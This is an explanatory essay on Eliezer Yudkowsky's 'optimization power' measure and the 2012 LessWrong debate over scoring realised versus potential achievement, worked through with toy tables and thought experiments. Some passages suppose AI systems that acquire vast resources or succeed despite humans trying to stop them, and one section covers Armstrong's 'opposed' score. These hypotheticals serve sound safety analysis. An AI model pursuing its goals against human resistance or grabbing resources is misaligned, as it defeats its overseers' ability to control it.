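# Measuring optimization power by potential or by realised achievement

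## Optimization power and the dispute over what to count

Optimization power is a proposed measure, in bits, of how strongly a process steers the world towards outcomes that rank high in some ordering. The process can be anything that does this reliably, such as a person, a chess program, a company or natural selection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced the measure in a series of blog essays in 2008. He wanted a way to discuss what a powerful AI might do to the world without first settling whether a machine can be "really" intelligent.

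One can compute optimization power from the outcome a process actually brought about in its circumstances, or from the outcomes it would bring about from many different starting points. A gifted engineer alone on a desert island scores badly by the first method and may score very well by the second. In June 2012, contributors to LessWrong, a forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays, argued over which score should be called optimization power, which depends on what people want the number for.

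### From a small target to a number of bits

Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) begins with the example of a Toyota Corolla. The car contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and arranging them at random would not produce a vehicle of any kind. Randomly rearranging only the parts of the air conditioner would nearly always produce a car without working air conditioning. The Corolla's designers hit a tiny target in an enormous space of possible arrangements, and optimization power measures how small that target is.

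The calculation needs a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, and a baseline distribution, which gives the probability each outcome would have if the process were not at work. Working out what the world would look like without the process is itself a hard problem. In the simplest case, the baseline treats every outcome as equally likely, and the calculation only requires counting outcomes.

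The ordering has to be the right one for the process being measured, because nobody can judge how well a process steers without knowing which outcomes it is steering toward. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate this in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Alice likes pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, while Bob has the opposite tastes. If a pineapple pizza arrives, Alice has steered badly and Bob has steered well.

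With both inputs in hand, take the outcome that came about. Add up the baseline probability of that outcome and of every other outcome that ranks at least as high. The total is the share of the space that would have been as good or better, and the smaller the share, the smaller the target. The last step takes the base-two logarithm of one over that share:

$$\text{OP}(x) = \log_2 \frac{1}{P(\text{an outcome at least as good as } x)}$$

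Here $x$ is the outcome and $P$ is the baseline distribution. A process whose outcome is in the best millionth of the space gets about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is a little over a million.

The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. Yudkowsky noted in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) that getting a play as good as Shakespeare's by randomly reordering a book's letters would take far more than a trillion tries. The logarithm also means that scores for independent sets of outcomes can be added. A process that lands in the best quarter of one set (2 bits) and the best eighth of another (3 bits) has landed in the best thirty-second of the two combined (5 bits).

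In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, illustrated the measure with a toy world. It has eight equally likely outcomes, X0 to X7, with utilities for the process from 0 to 7. The formula gives the following scale.

| Outcome reached | Outcomes at least as good | Share of the space | Optimization power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X7 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
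| X6 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| X5 | 3 | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| X4 | 4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| X3 | 5 | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| X2 | 6 | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| X1 | 7 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| X0 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The calculation uses only the ranking of outcomes. Armstrong pointed out that if the utility of X7 rose from 7 to ten trillion, reaching it would still score 3 bits. Scores are also never negative, and the worst outcome scores 0, so a process that picks at random gets a positive score on average. With these eight outcomes, it would average about 1.1 bits and score the full 3 bits one time in eight.

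A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* raised a statistical worry about the formula, which adds up the probability of every outcome at least as good as the actual one, much as a p-value does for results at least as extreme as the observed one. If we know that any optimizer in the area would manage 100 bits or more, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence that no optimizer was involved, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. The bits measure how unusual the outcome is under the baseline, but inferring whether a particular process produced the outcome also depends on what else we know about that process.

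In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky considered scoring a system by the average utility of the outcomes it achieves. He rejected the idea because utilities have no fixed scale. Multiplying them all by 5, or adding 3 to each, changes the average but leaves the preferences the same. Utility therefore gives no common unit for comparing two minds with different goals, so he preferred rarity, which does.

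Because optimization power measures how rare an outcome is, an easy task can score higher than a hard one. A commenter on that essay, Toby, compared two tasks. In the first, a program must output 10 million bits with no two neighbours different. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success earns 9,999,999 bits of optimization power, although a few lines of code can produce either string. In the second, the program must output 10 million bits that play as a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so the score is lower, but most people would call this task harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because a human sees the short program at once, and that a searcher who had to test random strings against a black box would find it the harder of the two. He wanted to keep optimization power as the basic quantity and build human notions of impressiveness from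 it.

Armstrong, crediting the commenter Tim Tyler, described a similar oddity. An agent whose goal is to print the smallest possible non-negative number will print 0 on any printer. If the printer has room for twenty digits instead of ten, the same agent's score doubles, from about 33 bits to about 66, because there are many more ways it could have done worse. Part of the score therefore comes from the outcome space, regardless of skill, luck or circumstance.

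### Ability or achievement

Yudkowsky's wording supports both readings. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* describes a mind's power as its "ability to hit small targets in a large search space", and a mind can have an ability without using it. The method in *Optimization*, however, starts from the observed outcome, which happened once, in one place, with whatever help was available.

His intended use of the measure suggests that it should track ability more than achievement. He proposed inferring a mind's preferences from some of the evidence about it, using those preferences to estimate its power, and then using both to predict what it will bring about next. For example, you can predict that the chess computer Deep Blue will win without knowing which move it will make. This only works if the power a mind has shown in the past carries over to the future. The prediction will be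 wrong if the bits measured earlier came from a lucky break or borrowed tools.

Readers spotted the problem early. Under *Optimization*, a commenter called Will wrote that he might be able to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but on a desert island he could build only a litter, or maybe a wooden bicycle. His skills are the same in both places, but the targets he can hit are very different. Yudkowsky answered that this was one reason he wrote about "optimization processes" and avoided "optimizer". He said no single person or crew can produce a nuclear power plant, because it depends on a whole economy and generations of earlier science, even if much of the work falls in the final stretch.

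That answer widens the process to include the helpers, which is a fair way to score an economy. But it gives no separate score to the man on the island, and measuring one participant's contribution to a result still requires deciding which parts of the process to count as that participant's.

Robin Hanson, the economist whose blog carried the essays, commented on *Measuring Optimization Power* that it was not yet clear what distinguished optimization power from wealth and power, which also let people reach goals that were unlikely beforehand. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with raw bits in a single domain. He proposed dividing optimization power by the resources spent, so that intelligence would mean efficient optimization. Natural selection would then rank far below human engineers, since it took billions of years and vast numbers of organisms to get its results.

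Hanson thought that simply dividing optimization power by resources made little sense, and Yudkowsky conceded much of the point in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. Suppose one mind achieves 40 bits of optimization with a trillion computing operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratios are equal, yet the second mind is probably much better designed. Yudkowsky allowed that he might have to give up on a single figure and settle for a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. He still used raw optimization power to measure impact. Although he invented that measure, he did not expect it to exclude the effects of wealth or position, and he looked to intelligence, a separate quantity, for that.

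In *The mistake of conflating intelligence*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recounts a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel concluded that he had defined power rather than intelligence. A president gets things done largely because hundreds of millions of people accept the authority of the office, so a score based on results will count their cooperation along with whatever the president contributes.

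### The exchange of June 2012

Armstrong worked on the risks of advanced AI and hoped that a good measure of optimization might help specify an AI with deliberately limited impact. In May 2012 he asked on LessWrong, in *How to measure optimisation power*, whether anyone had an agreed and fully rigorous measure. One objector said that Yudkowsky's definition ignored time and computing resources. Exhaustive search, which tries every possibility, would get the highest score if it ran for long enough, and its score after ten minutes would differ from its score after ten years.

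Armstrong did not see this as a defect, provided the score belongs to a particular system, including its code, its hardware and the power available to it. If an AI relies on exhaustive search and somebody will smash it in a year unless it produces something, it will achieve nothing and score zero. Its optimization power would also fall close to zero if it faced competent opponents. He did agree with the objector that it would be a mistake to define a single score "floating platonically above the agent".

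Another participant in the thread recalled an alternative, which he credited to someone called Carl. It would define optimization power as the capacity to achieve narrow goals across a canonical set of environments. He added that this was far from a formal definition.

Two weeks later, on 8 June, Armstrong defended the outcome-based reading at greater length. He wrote that the measure uses the state a system actually achieved, so it reflects how powerful the system is in practice. He accepted that on this reading an idiot king has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant. He did not consider this a drawback, because he thought the aim was to measure how powerful a system is, not how powerful it might have been in other circumstances.

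A commenter disagreed, arguing that potential achievement is the better thing to measure because a useful concept should be encapsulated, meaning that it should not include properties of the rest of the environment. The commenter accepted Armstrong's main premise, that the dangerous optimizers are those with actual power, but proposed defining optimization power as what a process could achieve. A process with a lot of it would then be called potentially dangerous, given an environment conducive to it.

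This concession limits the proposal, because if danger depends on actual power, a potential score alone cannot settle how dangerous a system is. Someone also has to describe the environment, which the encapsulated measure deliberately leaves out. The commenter would separate two facts that Armstrong's number combines, but this is progress only if they can be measured separately.

Armstrong's position also has a drawback, which the thread did not discuss at length. It scores a process by the outcome achieved, so the score is available only afterwards. If the outcome is harmful and irreversible, that is too late for a warning. An earlier score requires predicting the outcome in the actual circumstances, and that prediction has to draw on some estimate of what the system can do.

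A further objection in the thread was that measuring optimization power by the achieved outcome is like crediting a lottery winner with good judgement, even though the ticket was a bad purchase at the time. The commenter suggested fixing a set of starting states and scoring the process by either the worst result it would reach from any of them or its expected result under a probability distribution over them.

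Armstrong replied that his argument had so far covered only worlds where every outcome is certain. If outcomes are probabilistic, one can treat "holding a lottery ticket" as the state the buyer achieved, and that state generally has negative expected value. This resolves the lottery case but not the case of the idiot king, who holds the throne with certainty. Averaging over chance still scores a process only in the circumstances it happens to occupy. Scoring it across a set of starting states varies those circumstances, which departs further from Yudkowsky's recipe.

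Armstrong did not think the achieved-outcome score fully captured how dangerous a system is. He called it a very imperfect measure of how powerful a system is, and tentatively suggested an "opposed" version, which would measure the optimization power a system would have if humans were trying to stop it. Even that would give a low score to a highly capable system whose goals were nearly impossible, so he wondered whether the difference between the ordinary and opposed scores might be more informative. Although he defended measuring actual achievement, the opposed score he suggested for assessing danger depends on what would happen under conditions that may not hold.

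### Two questions in one dispute

Realised optimization power is a score computed from the outcome a process actually reached. Potential optimization power is a score computed from the outcomes a process would reach across a set of starting states or environments. A starting state is the circumstances in which a process begins, including its resources, access and opponents. Will's junkyard and his island are examples. The environment is everything in the model that is not part of the process. A measure has encapsulation if it depends only on the process, not on its environment.

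The June 2012 commenter treated two claims as one, that potential power is the better quantity to measure and that it is encapsulated. Either could be true without the other. Potential power might be worth measuring even if it depends partly on the environment, as long as it predicts behaviour better than a single outcome does. It might also be perfectly encapsulated but of little use to someone who needs to know what a particular system, with its particular network access, is about to do.

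The difference is easier to see in a model that defines power as a property of the process. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) represents optimizing power as a parameter, $k$, that controls how far an optimizer shifts probability towards high-value states. One of its examples, the Boltzmann optimizer, leaves the initial distribution unchanged when $k$ is 0. In a world of four states, setting $k$ to 1 moves probability from the two worse states to the two better ones. At $k = 10$, nearly all the probability is on the best state.

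The standard form of that optimizer weights each state by $e$ raised to $k$ times its utility. Applied to Armstrong's eight outcomes with $k = 1$, it reaches X7 about 63% of the time and X6 about 23% of the time, and its realised optimization power averages roughly 2.5 bits. Although $k$ stays fixed, the realised score varies between runs and may be 3 bits, 2 bits or, very occasionally, 0.

But $k$ is not a universal unit. The same paper describes another optimizer that puts all the probability on a best state as soon as $k$ rises above 0, so a $k$ of 0.1 means certain success for that optimizer but only a slight shift in probability for the Boltzmann one. Bits at least allow a comparison between the two. The encapsulation here is an assumption of the model, and an observer of a real system has no value of $k$ to read.

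A later discussion showed how hard it is to get encapsulation by adjusting the formula. In a comment on *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012), a LessWrong post that tried to make Yudkowsky's definition more rigorous, one reader wanted to separate optimization power from physical power, since a man in a prison cell is no less intelligent for having less freedom. The commenter proposed keeping the world as it is and replacing only the agent's output with random noise, which for a human brain would mean random signals down the spinal cord. The score is then the gap between the expected utility of what the agent does and the average over everything it could have done. A paralysed person isn't penalised, because no signal from the brain would have moved the arm anyway.

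AlexMennen, another commenter, liked the idea and suggested dividing the gap by the standard deviation across the agent's options, so that rescaling the utilities would not change the score. This also helps the prisoner, whose score would otherwise fall just because his actions in a cell make little difference. AlexMennen's one reservation was that paralysis from nerve or muscle damage would leave the score unchanged, while paralysis from brain damage might lower it, even though the arm is equally useless in both cases. The proposer was content with that, since the aim had been to excuse only limits that lie beyond the signals leaving the brain. Whether an injury lowers a person's score therefore depends on where the measurer draws the line between process and environment.

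## Thought experiments about skill, luck and position

### Thrones, networks and passwords

The idiot king has more realised optimization power than the brilliant peasant because each man is measured from his own position, the king on a throne and the peasant in a village. Potential optimization power compares them from the same positions. Suppose both men want the kingdom to prosper, and its condition can take any of the eight values in Armstrong's toy world. The king reaches X6 from the throne, which scores 2 bits, and the peasant reaches X3 from the village, which scores 0.68 bits. If they swapped places, the peasant would reach X7 from the throne, scoring 3 bits, and the king would reach X0 from the village, scoring 0 bits. The peasant does better from both starting states, so he has more potential optimization power whatever probabilities the measurer assigns to those states.

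That result holds only if the peasant is good at ruling. If he has no idea how a court works, he may reach only X4 from the throne, for 1 bit, while still doing better than the king in the village. If we then average each man's bits over the two positions, the king comes out ahead whenever the probability of being on the throne is above about 40%. The measurer has to decide how much weight to give ruling relative to farming.

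An inherited throne also makes position and skill look more separate than they usually are. Patel (2026) points out in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that if intelligence means achieving one's goals, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. But Stalin was a cobbler's son, and gaining office was one of his achievements. His office is part of the starting state if the measurement begins in 1945, but part of the outcome if it begins in 1900, and the realised score then includes whatever political skill and luck took him there.

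Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, is a real counterpart to the brilliant peasant. Patel argues that Britain could build an empire partly because it had many people like Trevithick. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that pursuing large goals takes both intelligent planning and social control, which usually come from different people. One AI might have both a great physicist's understanding and a politician's feel for people, and thousands of its copies might pursue the same ends. If so, AI systems' achievements would match their abilities more often than people's do.

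In Armstrong's other example of position, a naive search algorithm spread across the internet has more optimization power than a much better program running on Colossus, the British codebreaking computer from the Second World War. A naive search that tests $N$ random candidates and keeps the best will typically land in about the best $1/N$ of the space, which gives it roughly $\log_2 N$ bits. If one modern machine tests a billion candidates, it gets about 30 bits, and a million such machines together get about 50. The better program might get 40 bits on Colossus, where the naive search would get far fewer.

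Running both programs on the same machine reverses Armstrong's ranking. That is the right test for choosing which program to install, but predicting which of the two running systems will crack a code first requires comparing them on their existing hardware.

When an agent's advantage is a throne or a network, it is clear what to swap. A reader of Yudkowsky's essays offered a harder case, in which the village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot now has vastly more optimization power than Einstein, although nobody would call him more intelligent. His advantage comes from an action that he can think of and Einstein can't, rather than from status or strength, so he keeps it wherever the measurer puts him.

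The idiot's potential score therefore depends on what the measurer varies. If he moves from city to city, he stays rich. But suppose the password could be any of the roughly 209 billion strings of eight lowercase letters. Opening the account then scores about 38 bits in the one world where the password he remembers is correct. In all the others he can't get in, so his average is almost zero, no better than Einstein's would be from a single guess.

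Varying the password removes the benefit of a tip-off, but the same method can also remove the benefit of skill. A surgeon's knowledge of anatomy would be useless in worlds where bodies had a different layout, yet most people would count that knowledge as part of the surgeon's skill. Anyone defining a potential score therefore has to decide which facts a process may rely on.

### A mind with no outputs

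Another of Yudkowsky's readers imagined a vastly intelligent AI on a disk, with power and sensors but no internet connection, robot arm, human contact or any other way to affect the outside world. It can only think about what it would do if it could act. The reader objected that a definition of intelligence based on steering the world would not count this AI as intelligent at all.

A disconnected AI still has a positive realised score on average, because the world goes on as if the AI were absent and the outcome comes from the baseline distribution. In Armstrong's toy world, the average would be about 1.1 bits, the same as for a brick or any process that picks at random. The potential score distinguishes the AI from the brick, provided the starting states include some in which the AI has a connection.

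Measuring a system by its potential requires finding out what it would do in situations it isn't in. When a commenter asked whether the chess computer Deep Blue would stop being intelligent without a human to move its pieces, someone replied by asking how anyone could tell a Deep Blue with no outputs from an inert metal box. Another reader joked that a tree near his home was an excellent chess player, if only it could communicate. The joke is a fair objection to unsupported claims about potential, but Deep Blue differs from the tree because an engineer can connect it to an output and see what happens, or inspect its program beforehand, while connecting a tree to a chessboard would produce no chess.

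The line between process and environment is less obvious in a case from the comments on *Optimization*. Two identical computers are locked underground on the moon, with software that could make either of them a very powerful optimization process. Only one has enough chemical and thermal energy nearby to build up to fusion power and get out. The commenter asked whether the energy should count as part of the process, and how much of the universe must be included to give a process a unique score. Another commenter thought he would end up judging by results.

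If the energy is not counted as part of the process, the two computers have the same potential score, because each would do what the other does in its place. If it is counted, they are different processes, and only one is powerful. The first choice is natural because the commenter's machines are identical, but a person deciding which site to guard would still need to know where the energy is.

Yudkowsky accepted that a change to someone's body can change their raw optimization power. A reader objected that, on his account, amputating a man's limbs would immediately make the man less intelligent. Yudkowsky replied that the man would become less powerful, and that someone who could still shape the world to his wishes without limbs must be very intelligent. The cases of the paralysed man and the prisoner raise the same difficulty.

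### Lottery tickets and lucky runs

A lottery winner's advantage differs from a king's because the winner had no special position before the draw. A £1 ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of £500,000 loses the buyer 50p on average. If the baseline is a person who tosses a coin to decide whether to buy, the baseline probability of a win is one in two million, so a winner's realised score is about 21 bits. A person who keeps the pound gets about 1 bit, and a losing buyer gets 0.

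Averaging over draws corrects the ranking, because the buyer gets 21 bits once in a million tries, for a mean of about 0.00002 bits, while the person who keeps the pound gets 1 bit every time. Armstrong's reply reaches the same ranking by treating "holding a ticket" as the outcome. A ticket is worth 50p on average, so holding one ranks below "keeping the pound", and the purchase scores 0 bits even if the ticket later wins.

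His reply works when the measurer lists the gambles as outcomes from the start. Armstrong showed that scoring each possible result separately and averaging the bits doesn't work. In his toy world, an even chance of X7 and X4 would average 2 bits, the same as a certain X6. If the utility of X7 rises to ten trillion, the gamble becomes far better than X6, but both still score 2 bits. If the utility of X6 then rises to ten trillion minus one, X6 is worth almost twice as much as the gamble, and the scores are still equal.

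Adding every possible gamble to the list of outcomes can also make a score infinite. This happens to the score for getting X7 for certain if the baseline spreads probability evenly over all mixtures of the eight outcomes, because that certainty is a single point with probability zero. Armstrong concluded that the measurer has to settle the list of possible outcomes, including any gambles, before scoring anything.

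Potential optimization power has the same problem if it averages bits over starting states, as in the example of the peasant who rules badly. The commenter who raised the lottery objection in 2012 corrected his proposal. He would first find the process's worst or expected result across the starting states, then measure how much of the outcome space is better than that result. The worst-case version needs only a ranking of outcomes, but the expected version needs utilities, which Yudkowsky had tried to avoid.

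Luck also matters when a process runs several times. One of Yudkowsky's later readers imagined a machine that works on a puzzle with eight equally likely states, leaving it in the best state with some unknown probability and in the second-best state otherwise. In three runs, the machine reaches the best state once and the second-best twice, for 7 bits in total, or 2.33 per run. If its true success rate is 99.99%, its long-run average is almost 3 bits per run, so the average from these three runs is too low.

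The reader proposed calling the score of a particular run "optimization pressure exerted" and keeping "optimization power" for the expected score. This also means a solver doesn't seem to gain power each time it is given another puzzle. But the expected score is still calculated for the machine in its actual circumstances, with the same puzzle and the same supply of electricity. The lottery and the puzzle solver are good reasons to average over chance, but they give no reason to score the process in different circumstances.

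### Goals that distort the score

Armstrong compared a system that wants to compose a brilliant sonnet with an otherwise identical system that wants to compose one while embodied in the Andromeda galaxy. The first system can succeed right away, but the second has to travel about 2.5 million light years and will probably fail, so it gets the lower score. Armstrong thought the second was plausibly more dangerous, presumably because it has a reason to acquire enormous amounts of energy and material.

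One commenter found this confusing, since a sonnet in Andromeda is a smaller target than a sonnet anywhere and should take more optimization power to hit. That is correct, and the second system would score higher if it succeeded, but it scores lower because it fails. Varying the circumstances doesn't help when the goal causes the low score. A potential score built from starting states on Earth is also low, because the system fails from nearly all of them.

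A very easy goal can hide just as much. One of Yudkowsky's readers described an AI that only wants a certain coin not to come up heads on its next flip. Chance alone gives it slightly better than even odds, so its highest possible score is slightly under 1 bit. Even if it vaporised the coin and then built a Dyson sphere (a shell of collectors around a star) to power an endless search for evidence that the coin had survived, it would still score under 1 bit. This holds from any starting state and in any environment where the flip is fair.

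Part of the trouble is that bits measure how rare an outcome is, not how much is at stake. *Measuring Optimization Power* describes a switch that determines whether the world survives, and setting it correctly is worth 1 bit. But the coin AI also produces something extremely rare, since almost no random arrangement of matter is a Dyson sphere. The formula doesn't count this rarity because the sphere is only a means to an end the AI ranks highly.

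In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky suggested a way to detect such means. A person who found alien machinery could recognise its cables as superb superconductors, and infer that something had optimized them, without knowing what the electricity was for. The coin AI could be detected by the same reasoning. But a score for energy collection uses an ordering the measurer chose, whereas Yudkowsky's formula uses the preference ordering of the process being measured.

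Trying every possible ordering doesn't solve this. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* proposed scoring a system against all goals and keeping the highest result, then noticed that the highest-scoring goal would tend to be that the laws of physics hold, which every system achieves perfectly. A useful list of goals has to exclude such cases, so a potential measure that varies goals requires choosing which goals to include as well as which starting states.

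### Hanson's objection and the efficiency answer

The king, the idiot with the password and the computer with fuel all illustrate Hanson's 2008 objection that wealth and power also let people reach goals that were unlikely beforehand. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* replied that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, since you can buy a phone that smart engineers designed instead of designing one yourself. This explains how money gets results, but it strengthens Hanson's objection, because the buyer's score then includes the engineers' ability.

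The next day, Yudkowsky proposed his own answer, that intelligence is efficient cross-domain optimization. An intelligent process, on this definition, can steer the world in many kinds of situations while using few resources. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov at chess, but Kasparov could have kicked the computer off the table. That would have taken far less optimization than winning at chess, and Deep Blue had no way to foresee or resist it.

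This measures potential because it ranges over domains. Yudkowsky wanted an intelligence to do well even if people changed the rules or gave it problems it had never seen, and no single outcome can show that. He had already made a similar point in *Optimization*, where he wrote that an optimization process "squeezes the future into a particular region" from many different starting points. He used potential to decide whether something counts as an optimization process, though the formula in that essay scores one outcome.

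His measure still requires a choice of domains. Yudkowsky noted that, according to the "no free lunch" theorems, no mind can optimize well in every possible universe. Most possible universes are too disordered to learn from. He described the human domain as processes that aren't too complicated in orderly, lawful universes. That description includes both hives and dams but doesn't specify how much each should count.

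Dividing the bits achieved by the resources used still gives a realised score, since both numbers come from what happened. The ratio also fails to isolate the process. The random searcher gets about 10 bits from 1,024 tries and about 20 bits from roughly a million, so its bits per try fall by a factor of more than 500 when the same algorithm runs for longer.

A reader of Yudkowsky's second essay made a related objection to measuring intelligence by efficiency. Suppose an AI on a supercomputer thinks like a third-grader, and an AI on a phone, with a thousandth of the resources, thinks like a second-grader. The AI on the phone is more efficient, but most people would call the one on the supercomputer more intelligent.

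It is also unclear what to put in the denominator. If it includes all the money a person has, a large gift lowers their measured intelligence. Counting only what the task requires avoids that, but then the idiot with the password scores as brilliant, because logging in takes him only a few keystrokes. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* defined a resource as something useful for several goals that, once spent on one, is no longer available for the others. The money in the account fits that definition, but the password doesn't, since using it leaves it intact. Yudkowsky saw a similar problem with memory, and asked how much resource he would have used if he wrote an essay by drawing on a thousand unique memories.

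Yudkowsky's fallback, which partially orders systems by what they do with the same resources, handles position better than the ratio does. To defend ranking human engineers above natural selection, he asked in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* what engineers would produce if they too had 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments. He thought their products would be overwhelmingly superior to biology. Nobody has run that test, so the comparison depends on what engineers would do from a starting state they have never occupied, just as the peasant example depends on what the peasant would do on the throne.

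One reader observed that IQ tests forbid mechanical aids and fix the time allowed, which removes most of the advantage of wealth but not the effects of education. These tests are meant to compare minds under equal conditions. Computer Go contests compare whole systems, since entrants can bring their own hardware and are judged by whether they win.

### The dispute over exhaustive search

Tim Tyler, the commenter who had noticed the effect of printer size, also raised the objection about exhaustive search. He first made it in a 2008 comment on *Optimization*, and in 2012 he told Armstrong that he saw no point in a measure of "optimisation power" that gave "a brain-dead algorithm full marks".

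Armstrong replied that the score belongs to the code, the hardware and the available power together. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ candidates and a machine tests a trillion a second, so that a complete search takes about 40 billion years. If a person will destroy the machine after one year and only a finished search counts, the machine achieves nothing, as Armstrong said. If it can output the best candidate found so far, it still scores about 65 bits. Its score therefore depends on two facts about its situation, the deadline and whether partial success counts.

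Tyler accepted in *How to measure optimisation power* that his objection was mostly ineffective, because the measurer can build limits on time and computing into the environment. He added that these limits usually belong at least partly to the agent. But a score that includes them can't tell a programmer choosing between algorithms how good exhaustive search is as an algorithm.

He also complained that the score applies to one problem at a time, while the word "power" suggests something general. Another commenter in that thread gave the example of two programs. One finds the number that must be added to $x$ to give $z$. The other finds the true-or-false settings that give a logical formula a required value, a task for which the commenter knew of no generally tractable method. If random guessing is equally likely to succeed at both tasks, the programs get the same score, even though the first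 does only what an ordinary calculator can do and the second would transform computing.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, had made a similar point in 2008. He argued that a tiny target in a huge space can be trivial to find, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically out of reach. Yudkowsky replied in *Optimization* that people should distinguish the difficulty of a problem, the optimization power exerted in solving it and the intelligence used. Legg answered that Yudkowsky had offered the bits as a measure of a mind's power, and that a very simple algorithm on modest hardware could get a massive score without being a powerful mind in any reasonable sense. Yudkowsky's distinction keeps the formula consistent, but it means giving up the idea that bits from one task measure a mind. Rerunning the calculator from a thousand starting states doesn't help if every run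 is another subtraction, because the starting states have to contain different kinds of problems.

### Scoring a system while people resist

Armstrong's "opposed" optimization power is the score a system would get if humans were trying to stop it. This measure removes some advantages that aren't the system's own, without swapping positions. Yudkowsky's contrast between an asteroid and a tiger shows how much opposition can matter. With enough warning, people could divert an asteroid with a can of black paint, and it would do nothing to restore its course. A tiger follows when its prey dodges, but people could still stop it with poisoned meat.

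The idiot king's power consists of other people's obedience, so he loses most of it at once if his subjects decide to stop him. The internet-wide search keeps its machines until somebody disconnects them. A score measured under opposition therefore discounts advantages that depend on cooperation more heavily than advantages that a system physically holds.

This is a potential score with a single, hostile starting state, and its value depends on the details of that state, such as whether the opponents notice the system on the first day or after a year, and whether they control its electricity. Three simple cases, scored on Armstrong's eight-outcome scale, also show a problem with his idea of using the difference between the ordinary and opposed scores.

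| System | Ordinary score (bits) | Opposed score (bits) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds unless people intervene | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Succeeds whatever people do | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Has a nearly impossible goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference between the two scores measures how much resistance reduces what a system achieves. It is zero both for a system nobody can stop and for one that would achieve nothing even unopposed, so a person worried about danger needs both scores, not just the difference. But even both scores fail to capture the danger of the sonnet writer bound for Andromeda, which might do great damage while failing at its goal.

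A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* proposed a more direct contest: put several optimizers in a room and see which is left at the end. He recognised that this works only if a much higher-ranked system nearly always beats a lower-ranked one. Contests don't always produce such a ranking. Yudkowsky mentions in *Optimization* that in evolution one gene variant can displace a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the first. The contestants would also need equal resources, since he thought the richer of two equally intelligent opponents would usually win.

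### Which cases favour which measure

A thought experiment can decide between the two measures only if both sides want the number for the same purpose, and in the cases of the idiot king and the internet-wide search they don't. Armstrong wanted to know how powerful a system is in its current position, and for that purpose the realised score ranks both pairs correctly. Someone choosing a new ruler or a program to install needs the potential score, so "power" refers to at least two quantities.

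The example of the AI on a disk favours the potential measure, because the person most likely to ask about the AI's power is someone deciding whether to connect it. A realised measure gives it the same score as a brick until that decision has been made. The two computers on the moon show that a measure of potential also needs a description of the site. The lottery winner is a reason not to score a single draw, but averaging over draws in the actual circumstances is enough to solve that problem.

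The bank password is a problem for both measures. The realised score counts a tip-off as ability, and the potential score can exclude the tip-off only after someone has decided which knowledge is luck. The sonnet, the coin and the calculator are harder cases because their scores are misleading from every starting state. To handle them, a potential measure must also vary the goals and problems, with a stated weight for each.

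## Formulas that score a process across many starting states

To give a process a potential score, a measurer lists the starting states, works out the result from each one and combines the results into a single number. Different ways of combining the results can give the same process different scores, and some need information that a preference ordering doesn't contain.

### A throne and a field

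In an invented example on Armstrong's eight-outcome scale, a brilliant person and an idiot both want a kingdom to prosper, and each could start on the throne or in a field. The brilliant person would reach X7 from the throne and X4 from the field, while the idiot would reach X6 and X0. The idiot is actually king, and the brilliant person is a peasant.

| Score in bits | Brilliant peasant | Idiot king |
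|---|---|---|
| From the throne | 3 | 2 |
| From the field | 1 | 0 |
| Realised | 1 | 2 |
| Equal-weight average of the bits | 2 | 1 |
| Minimum | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility, then count outcomes | 2 | 0.68 |

Only the realised score puts the idiot ahead. The minimum is the worst-case rule from the June 2012 thread, and it guarantees that the brilliant person will deliver at least 1 bit from either place. But it depends only on the worst result, so a plodder who reaches X4 from both places ties with the brilliant person. If the list includes a dungeon from which nobody can do better than X0, both people score 0 and the minimum can't rank them.

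The last row follows the other rule from that thread, which averages the results first and then counts outcomes. The idiot's utilities of 6 and 0 average 3, which is the utility of X3. Five of the eight outcomes are at least that good, so the score is log₂(8/5), or 0.68 bits, whereas averaging the idiot's bits gives 1. The order matters because bits don't rise evenly with utility. Moving from X0 to X1 adds 0.19 bits and moving from X6 to X7 adds 1 bit, although each move adds one unit of utility. The brilliant person happens to get 2 bits under both rules. Utilities of 7 and 4 average 5.5, and two of the eight outcomes are better than that.

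Averaging utilities requires numbers, but a preference ordering gives only ranks. If X0 is a famine with a utility of −100, the idiot's average falls to −47, seven outcomes are better, and the score drops to 0.19 bits. If X0 is instead worth 0, and X6 and X7 are worth 100 and 101, the idiot's average is 50. Only two outcomes are at least that good, so the idiot scores 2 bits, the same as the brilliant person. The ranking of the eight outcomes and the average of the bits are the same in every version. But averaging bits treats a bit as worth the same everywhere on the scale, which is the flaw Armstrong found when he scored gambles that way.

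With only an ordering of results, a measurer can find the worst, the best, the median or another percentile, but can't take a mean. In *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, Alex Altair doesn't treat this as a defect in the idea of optimization. He takes optimization to mean only that a system's state moves up an ordering, and thinks utilities are needed only for an agent that has to choose between gambles. He works with deterministic systems, where each starting state leads to one outcome.

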